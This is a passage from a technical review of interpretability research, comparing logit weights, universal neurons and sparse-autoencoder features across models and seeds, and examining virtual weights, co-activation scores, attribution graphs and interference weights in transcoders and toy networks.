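There is also no single correct dictionary. A has one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. At any given size, a feature may be a blend of several finer ones, and two dictionaries may blend them differently. Several features in A respond to Arabic script, and one of them fires on the prefix "al-", where the main feature does not. Since only the sum of their contributions reaches the softmax, two features that fire together could have weights of +2 and −2 on some token with no effect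 on the predictions. A model trained from another seed might divide the work among its features differently, in which case both models would do the same job but their individual logit weights would disagree.

Incomplete training could also contribute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Nicholas Turner and colleagues tried to reproduce tables of virtual weights for the attention heads of small transformers and found the results unexpectedly sensitive to details of training. In their best runs, between a quarter and three quarters of the three-token patterns in the tables made sense. They warn that if fewer than about a tenth make sense, one may be interpreting mirages. A and B were trained with the same recipe for a very long time, so gross failures are unlikely, but some of their random starting values may have survived where they hardly affected the loss.

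The ablations in *Towards Monosemanticity* address only part of this. Bricken and colleagues used them to check the three ways logit weights can overstate a feature's effect. One ablation tests all three because it runs the real model on real text. Removing the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely across a wide range of activations. In one of the examples it also made a full stop more likely, so the feature had been slightly lowering the probability of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. Bricken and colleagues also held the feature at its maximum after the numbers 1 to 10, and the model's continuation changed to match the feature.

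These results all confirm the favoured group, but each ablation removes a whole feature, including both its wanted and unwanted weights. The formula above shows why the result mostly reflects the tokens that were already plausible. To learn whether a particular weight in the cloud is useless, harmful or subtly useful, one has to remove that weight alone. Ablation also can't show that the dictionary is accurate, because it subtracts the same direction whose accuracy is in doubt.

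Training two autoencoders on transformer A with different seeds and comparing their logit weights would test the dictionary directly, because any scatter between the two lists would have to come from the dictionaries. Nanda did train a second autoencoder on the same model, but he did so to study a cluster of very rare features. Their shared encoder direction was nearly the same in both autoencoders, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their decoder directions had little in common even within one dictionary. The token-to-logit path avoids the problem because its inputs and outputs are vocabulary tokens, so it needs no dictionary. The 2026 study found interference there too, so dictionary error cannot be the only cause, although how much it added to the scatter in the 2023 comparison remains unknown.

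## 2024 and early 2025: neurons and features compared across more models

The October 2023 comparison involved two one-layer transformers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to deeper models and more seeds. It used retrained copies of GPT-2 small (12 layers) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers), with five seeds of each. Because it compared single neurons, errors in a dictionary could not affect the result.

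For each neuron in the first model, they computed the activation correlation with every neuron in each of the other four models over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match in each. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. As a baseline, they therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons and searched again. The difference is what they call the excess correlation of neuron $i$:

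$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with random mixture $j$. If neurons were no different from other directions in their layer, the mixtures would match just as well and $\varrho_i$ would be near zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge having no principled reason for that threshold. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small, so size alone can't explain the difference between those two models.

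Comparing two seeds would have identified most of the universal neurons found with five, because a universal neuron's best match in the most similar of the four other models was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. The most common type of universal neuron fires on one particular word or piece of a word. Others respond to a comma in the previous position, to the position in the text or to medical writing. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a neuron that fires on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

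### The shape of a neuron's logit weights

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the neurons do to the output. A neuron's logit weights are $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Reading 50,257 of them for each of nearly 100,000 neurons is impractical, so they summarised each list by the shape of its distribution. They set the mean to zero by centring the unembedding, much as Bricken and colleagues had set the median to zero. That leaves the variance and two further statistics. For logit weights $\ell_t$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

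$$\text{skew} = \text{average of}\left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \text{average of}\left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can raise it sharply, and the sign of the skew indicates which side they are on. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew because they raise a small set of related tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One raises numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, such as one that lowers tokens containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons have high variance instead, because they move most of the vocabulary. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

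These statistics can find a favoured group of tokens without a second model. In the earlier illustration, where a feature favours 1% of the vocabulary at 5.5 times the noise, the skew is about 1.1 and the kurtosis about 8. If the feature favours only one token in 10,000, at ten times the noise, the kurtosis is about 4.0, whereas chance variation around 3 is only about 0.05. The logit-weight correlation in that case was indistinguishable from zero.

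However, kurtosis doesn't show whether the extreme weights are useful, because leakage from a strong weight can also lengthen the tail. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran automated tests for whether the tokens a neuron affected shared a property, such as containing a digit. Many of the universal neurons had very clear interpretations, and almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

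All five copies of GPT2-medium showed a very similar pattern over depth. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern, which suggests that it doesn't come from GPT-2's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

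Suppression neurons also show why researchers shouldn't dismiss a logit weight as harmful just because it lowers the correct token's logit. The neurons that lower the logits of year tokens fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that it works with prediction neurons for the same tokens to produce a better-calibrated estimate.

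### The roles they tested by intervention

Gurnee and colleagues did not test the prediction and suppression neurons by changing their activations. They intervened only on two other kinds of neuron, whose main effects do not appear in logit weights.

The first kind was discovered through an unusual neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium. Its logit weights had the lowest variance in the model, yet its weights were among the largest. Training penalised large weights, so these probably had some use. The neuron writes mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, but its output still increases the standard deviation $\sigma$ by which the final layer normalisation divides its input. A larger $\sigma$ shrinks all the logits together, which makes the prediction less confident without changing the order of the tokens. For example, if $\sigma$ doubles, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become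 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

To test this, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased $\sigma$ and the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron in the previous layer, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that the neurons can have these effects, but not that the model normally uses them this way. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. The standard calculation of logit weights treats $\sigma$ as a constant, so it misses the neuron's effect on $\sigma$, which appears to be its main function.

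The second kind of neuron switches attention heads off. Many heads attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply. For the median head in GPT2-medium, what the head copies from that token is 19.4 times smaller than what it copies from an average token. Gurnee and colleagues removed one neuron's contribution from the input of a single head and left every other path unchanged. Where the neuron had been active, removing its contribution made the head attend less to the first token and increased the head's output. They give five further examples of neurons that turn heads off or on. These neurons affect the model's output through attention heads, a path that their direct logit weights exclude.

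### Two dictionaries for one model

Since so few neurons recurred, Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with dictionary features. But training a dictionary also involves a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which first appeared in 2025, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured the seed's effect by training several sparse autoencoders on one model. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

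They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

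Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gave 53% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The Llama comparison changes both the model and the dictionary size, but larger dictionaries also overlapped less within Pythia-160M. Longer training increased the overlap.

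The activation function also affected the overlap. Most of these dictionaries used TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active features at each position and sets the rest to zero. Allowing more active features reduced the overlap. Dictionaries that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable. Earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared between smaller dictionaries of this type on GPT-2. Bricken and colleagues also used this type, with only 4,096 features, so their dictionaries were probably more stable than those with 30% overlap. However, they trained their two dictionaries on different tokens, which Paulo and Belrose did not.

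A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be interpretable. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy where the feature fired. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. When comparing models, a second model may therefore have a feature that its dictionary lacks.

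Shared features can also have different logit weights. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 share just under half of their squared length ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). If the unembedding scales all directions equally, their logit weights will have a correlation of about 0.7, even within a single model. Comparing two models therefore requires a same-model baseline.

### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) included this baseline in *Towards Universality*. They mainly compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it over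 1 million tokens.

The average best correlation was 0.681. For a second Pythia trained from another seed it was 0.725, and for new dictionaries on the same Pythia it was 0.806. Against random dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity, the average would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. The order of the three main results stayed the same in other settings:

| Setting | Same Pythia, new dictionaries | Second Pythia | Mamba |
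|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| TopK dictionaries | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the main experiment, changing only the dictionaries lowers the average from a perfect 1 by 0.194. Changing the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by another 0.044. These drops are differences between averages of best matches, so they need not be additive, but in every row the dictionary accounts for more than half of the total shortfall. Without the first column, where only the dictionaries change, the whole shortfall would seem to come from differences between models.

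The effect of architecture is also small enough that details of the method can hide it. When Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba to Pythia instead, the average rose to 0.74, higher than the average for two Pythia models. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are easier to match.

Simpler features tend to have higher correlations. Those with correlations near 1 mostly fire on a single token or a fixed phrase, and even the shuffled transformer had single-token features. Features for broader themes tend to score between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair plainly respond to the same theme, because each may fire more strongly on different examples. Most features below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

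Wang and colleagues found better evidence of a shared mechanism in a circuit. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, both Transformers and Mamba tend to predict B. Transformers do this with two attention heads. One copies information about the previous token to each position, so that B carries a record of A, and the other uses that record to find B when A returns. Wang and colleagues traced the same process in Mamba by replacing activations along individual paths with activations from a slightly altered text. Mamba combines A and B with a different component and stores them one position later than expected, but the algorithm is the same. They did not quantify how similar the two circuits are.

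### Feature spaces and individual weights

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to comparing weights. They too paired features by activation correlation, using models with the same tokenizer, but then compared the decoder directions of the paired features. Two models' residual streams have unrelated coordinates, so the researchers used similarity measures that rotation does not affect.

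Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions in which each model's features vary, then finds the linear combinations of coordinates in one model that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. The score is the average of those correlations. Lan and colleagues measured a score of 0.70 for middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random.

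That result covers only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues discarded features for punctuation and padding, pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword, and features that shared a partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained. The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but not how much of the score is due to the selection.

The Gemma comparison also lacks a baseline score for dictionaries trained on the same model, and such baselines vary widely among smaller models. Two sets of dictionaries trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds averaged 0.376 between matching layers, lower than the score between the two Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute this to short training, because they used 100 million tokens and the public Pythia dictionaries used about 8 billion. Two dictionaries trained on a one-layer model of short children's stories scored 0.94.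 The Gemma score of 0.70 could therefore be close to the highest that the dictionaries allow, or well below it.

Their second measure is more relevant to interference. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model, then checks whether the two lists rank the pairs in a similar order. For directions of length 1,

$$\lVert d_i - d_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, d_i \cdot d_j$$

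so ranking distances amounts to ranking overlaps, and overlaps are what produce interference. The same pair of Gemma layers scored 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. The two models thus agreed on which features overlap more than chance would predict, but only weakly, and imperfect dictionaries could have weakened the agreement further.

None of these studies compared the logit weights of matched components token by token, as Bricken and colleagues had done for the Arabic features. Wang and colleagues had the dictionaries for this comparison for one model, two seeds and two architectures, but they compared only activations. Gurnee and colleagues had 1,253 universal neurons, whose logit weights come directly from the model's parameters, without dictionary error. They showed that neurons with the same kinds of roles recur at the same depths. However, a similar spread of skew and kurtosis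 in five models doesn't mean that matched neurons give similar weights to the same tokens.

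## March 2025: weighting connections by how often features fire together

Researchers can compare seeds to sort weights by whether they recur in another model. They can also sort weights within a single model by how often the two connected features are active together, because a connection usually does nothing if they never are. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and 18L, an 18-layer research model. Most of the weights they examined run from one feature to another rather than from a feature to a token's logit.

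### Virtual weights between transcoder features

Sparse autoencoders do not supply fixed weights between features in a deep model. MLP layers lie between an early feature and a late one, and how much of the early feature gets through them depends on which neurons the text activates. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide layer of sparse features that learns to give the same output from the same input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. An earlier feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ then contributes

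$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to the input of a later feature $t$ at the same position. Only $a_s$ depends on the text. The product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is a virtual weight, and it is the same for every input.

In GPT-2 small, many of these weights made sense. As a strict test, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features and guessed what each responds to without reading any text on which it fires. They traced one back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses, and correctly guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. Five guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One of the five right guesses was that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. However, the researchers chose which connections to follow partly by what was active on particular prompts, so they did not rely on the weights alone.

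Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output there. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Models often repeat the same information in successive layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of Copenhagen features seven steps long, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. However, a cross-layer transcoder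 may skip steps that the real model takes.

A cross-layer feature has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Its virtual weight to a later feature adds up those that come before the later feature reads the stream:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

This covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Attention heads can also carry a feature's output to other positions, and other features can pass its influence on, but the strength of both routes varies with the text.

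The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million. 18L has about 47 trillion pairs of features in different layers, each with its own virtual weight, and Haiku has roughly nine times as many. On average, only 88 features are active at a position in 18L and 235 in Haiku, so at a typical position in 18L, fewer than 4,000 of the 47 trillion weights connect two active features. Because so many features share a much smaller residual stream, some virtual weights will be large by chance.

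The researchers showed this with a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games. They listed its largest positive and negative virtual weights. Many of the features these weights connected it to were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

### Two scores based on use

To remove such connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

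$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\; V_{st}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions in a large sample of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ equals 1 where the target feature is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is the source's average contribution to the target, counting only positions where the target fires. Ameisen and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with computing this average earlier. The 2024 paper by Dunefsky and colleagues sets out the attribution for a single input, which is the quantity inside the average.

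ERA counts a weak activation of the target as much as a strong one, although weak activations are often less specific. The Arabic-script feature of 2023, for example, fired mostly on other text at its weakest activations. The second score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), therefore gives each position a weight proportional to the target's activation:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a_t\, a_s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[a_t\big]}\; V_{st}$$

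Suppose a sample has 1,000 positions, and the target fires at ten of them, with an activation of 4 at five positions and 1 at the other five. Three source features have an activation of 2 wherever they fire:

| Source | Virtual weight | Where it fires | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Only where the target is silent | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | The five positions where the target is weak | 0.030 | 1.2 |
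| C | 1 | All ten positions where the target fires | 0.020 | 2.0 |

For source C, the average of $a_t a_s$ is $(5 \times 4 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 \times 2)/1000 = 0.05$, and the average of $a_t$ is $25/1000 = 0.025$. Their ratio is 2, and multiplying it by the virtual weight of 1 gives a TWERA of 2. Source A has the largest virtual weight but scores zero. When A fires, it pushes the target upwards, but other inputs keep the target below its threshold, so the push has no effect on the rest of the model. C ranks first by TWERA despite having the smallest virtual weight of the three, while B ranks first by ERA.

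The denominator also makes rare and common targets comparable. If the target fired at the same ten positions in a sample of a million rather than a thousand, ERA would be a thousand times smaller, but TWERA would not change.

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. A second game-name feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee, both already prominent by raw weight, stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. But this improvement is hard to interpret, because features that fire on the same text tend to concern the same subject. A ranking by co-activation alone would look sensible even if the virtual weights were random. Shuffling the virtual weights and recomputing TWERA would show how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

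The researchers noticed that, besides removing large spurious weights, TWERA gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights. If we add to the example above a source D with an activation of 25 at every position and a virtual weight of only 0.1, its TWERA is 2.5, the highest of all. D adds 2.5 to the target's input at every position, so it can't explain why the target fires at some positions and not others. TWERA doesn't reflect this because it only uses positions where the target fires.

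Inhibition is a worse problem. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for declining to answer a question. If a negative weight always keeps its target from firing, the two features never fire together, and both scores are zero. Restricting the analysis to pairs that fire together therefore removes important connections along with interference.

Neither score applies directly to logit weights, because a logit has no threshold below which it is off. A useful score for logits has to reflect whether a token is plausible, as the effectiveness score of 2026 does by measuring the change in the output probabilities. Researchers also couldn't check ERA and TWERA against the right answer in 18L or Haiku, because nobody knew which weights were real. Olah and colleagues avoided this problem a few months later by using a toy model whose correct weights they knew.

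### How many weights go unused

The game feature is a single example, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined 1,000 features in 18L, with equal numbers from each layer. All were active on addition problems and appeared in the team's analyses of those problems. For each connection into or out of these features, the team computed the virtual weight and checked whether the two features it connects ever fired together in about 150 million tokens. They called the weight unused if the two features never fired together.

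Most weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. The researchers grouped weights by size, and in many groups of small weights fewer than 10% were ever in use. Large negative weights were also often unused, as expected if they suppress their targets. Most surprisingly, a significant proportion of extremely large positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were unused too. The paper gives the shares for each group but no overall total.

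Low use among small weights is weak evidence of interference, because most pairs of features would go unused in a sample of this size anyway. With 88 of 10 million features active at each position, 150 million tokens could bring together only about 1.2% of all pairs, even with no repeats. The sampled features may have been more active than average, but most of their pairs would still be unused. Low use among large positive weights is better evidence, because the model could have learned to use a strong connection that raises the target's activation. If such a connection never appears in use, it looks like an accident of overlap between features.

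Even so, some of those weights may matter for rare inputs. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire about 15 times in the sample. If a connection matters one in ten of the times the feature fires, the chance of missing it is $0.9^{15}$, or about one in five. The sample was about a twentieth of the 3 billion tokens that the researchers used to train the largest 18L transcoder, and a sample with more computer code or more Arabic would leave a different set of weights unused. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* acknowledges that the team had no further evidence that the unused weights were interference. It also describes the result as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the original appendix analyses 18L.

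### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Haiku, virtual weights were clearest when Ameisen and colleagues restricted their analysis to addition. They gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between those features made sense without adjustment by ERA or TWERA.

Some features detect one of the numbers, for example any number ending in 6. These feed lookup features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features feed features for the sum, so the feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from lookup features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

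There is reason to expect the lookup step even without this evidence, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Something like a lookup table has to come first. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

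The same approach in 18L leaves 2,931 features, or at most about 4 million pairs instead of 47 trillion. Raw weights become readable once the irrelevant features are removed, so their sizes must carry real information. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on every possible problem. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they mislabelled some of these features, and once mistook the "6 + 9" lookup feature for one about sums ending in 5. Most subjects allow no such check, so a connection that looks like interference may join two mislabelled features.

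### One prompt at a time

Narrowing the subject as far as possible leaves a single prompt, and this is what an attribution graph describes. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the likely output tokens and the transcoder's errors. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ includes both the direct route and routes through attention heads. To make these effects add up, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they have on the prompt. The edges into a feature then sum to its input before the threshold. A feature that is silent on the prompt gets no node, so the millions of weights between silent features never appear, and nobody has to decide whether they are interference. Olah and colleagues later wrote that avoiding interference weights had been their main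 reason for studying attribution graphs.

Researchers can also test a graph's predictions. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

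Interference can still enter a graph when two unrelated features happen to be active on the same prompt, because the virtual weight between them produces an edge. The edge is accurate in that the source does push the target up or down, but one prompt isn't enough to tell whether the push usually helps, usually harms or averages out to nothing.

The greater loss is generality, because one input can't show how two features interact on others. Dunefsky and colleagues had given the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. From that input alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a real case. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and built a graph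 for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. It then tested the features from the graph on about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. One feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Another promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even if the war started in 1790. In the original graph, both features look like parts of a general mechanism for choosing a later year.

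Collecting more graphs doesn't easily solve this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Graphs for similar prompts may therefore share few nodes, and researchers have to group features by hand before comparing the graphs. The team say they still aim for a description of circuits whose units and connections hold for every input, and they acknowledge that an attribution graph is valid only locally.

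## July 2025: a toy model in which the right weights are known

ERA and TWERA made lists of connections look more sensible, but nobody could say whether the connections they ranked lower in 18L were really interference. In July 2025, Olah and colleagues studied very small networks on a task they had designed, for which they knew the right value of every weight. They published the work as an informal note, compared it to early results a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and asked readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

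The researchers wanted to interpret a model's weights once for all inputs, instead of one prompt at a time. Interference weights make this harder, although they are real connections that carry signals and may help explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a model. The researchers think that, for safety purposes, one could probably ignore these weights and study only the rest, but they are not fully convinced. They suspect that the feasibility of whole-model analysis may depend on whether this is possible.

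### A storage problem read as a circuit

The first toy network is the one from 2022 in which Elhage and colleagues squeezed features into fewer dimensions and tried to recover them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

They used it to study how a network stores features, but you can also read the equation as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. If the network had a dimension for every feature, the identity matrix would do this perfectly. It has fewer dimensions than features, so its virtual weights are $U = W^\top W$ instead, and comparing $U$ with the identity shows which entries are wrong and by how much.

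### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. One definition starts from the ideal weights, which are roughly the weights that training would reach if it could set every entry of $U$ independently. Interference is whatever is left over:

$$U = U^{\text{ideal}} + U^{\text{interference}}$$

The other definition sets a single weight to zero and measures how much the loss rises:

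$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U)$$

Under a second definition, a weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this definition and calls the change in loss, $\Delta L$, the weight's helpfulness.

The definitions agree about the four-feature network from the start of the report, where features 1 and 2 share one dimension as opposites and features 3 and 4 share the other. Suppose each feature is fully active on a fifth of inputs and the loss is the squared error. The weight of −1 from feature 2 to feature 1 differs from its ideal value of 0, so it is interference by the first definition. It makes the output for feature 1 wrong whenever both features are active, which happens on 4% of inputs, so removing it lowers the loss by 0.04.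 That makes it interference by the second definition too. The weight of 1 from feature 1 to itself has its ideal value, and removing it raises the error on that output from 0.04 to 0.20, so it is not interference by either definition.

They come apart once weights are only partly right. Take one active input with value 1, no bias, an ideal weight $a$ and an observed weight $u$ that is zero or positive. The squared error is $(u-a)^2$ with the weight and $a^2$ without it, so

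$$\Delta L = a^2 - (u-a)^2 = u\,(2a-u)$$

In all four cases below, the observed weight is 0.3 away from its ideal value:

| Case | Ideal weight | Observed weight | Observed minus ideal | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.91 |
| Missing | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Inflated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Spurious | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 |

By the first definition, every row has the same amount of interference. By the second, the shrunken weight is very useful, the missing weight is irrelevant, and the inflated weight is harmful even though part of it belongs there. The first definition is needed to work out what the network would have computed with more room, while the second is better for deciding which existing weights to ignore.

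A weight whose ideal value is 0 can also be useful, because it may cancel interference from elsewhere. For example, two inputs that always fire together might have weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to an output that should stay inactive. Both weights would be 0 in the ideal circuit, but removing only the negative one makes the output fire when it shouldn't.

Something similar misled researchers about another toy network. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and beat a baseline that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a path that carried the inputs around the neurons through a fixed random embedding $W_E$. The embedding's directions overlapped slightly, so the path delivered $W_E^\top W_E\, x$ where the task called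 for $x$. The neurons were left with the target

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

and $M$ is the interference in that path with its sign reversed. The weights through the neurons correlated strongly with the entries of $M$. Measured against 100 separate ReLU functions, many of them would have looked like noise, although they lowered the loss that the network was trained on. When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$ from the target, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. The networks of Olah and colleagues have no path around the bottleneck, so this particular mistake can't affect them. But it shows that designing the task is not always enough to know the right weights.

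The note says that interference weights would go away if one made $U$ a matrix in its own right and continued training, but it cautions that real features are rarely pure, so the loss may slightly favour some of the interference. Training might also restore shrunken weights and add ones that the squeezed network had no room for. If several such matrices were trained together, the features might change. A safer approach is to leave the weights at their observed values and learn only which ones to switch off, with a small penalty for each weight kept. The note cites *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, in which Drori (2025) learned such masks for the virtual weights between features in a six-layer language model.

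### 100 features in 20 dimensions

In their first experiment, Olah and colleagues trained the identity network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so an average input had two active features. The table $U$ has 10,000 entries, and only the 100 on the diagonal should be nonzero.

One can work out how much interference this bottleneck forces on the network. $U$ is symmetric and has rank at most 20, so it has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues. If the network represents every feature at full strength, the diagonal entries are all 1 and the eigenvalues add up to 100. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries, and that total is smallest when the 20 eigenvalues are equal, at 5 each:

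$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; 20 \times 5^2 = 500$$

The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries. Their typical size is at least $\sqrt{400/9900}$, or about 0.20. Training can move this interference around, but it can't reduce the total without weakening some features.

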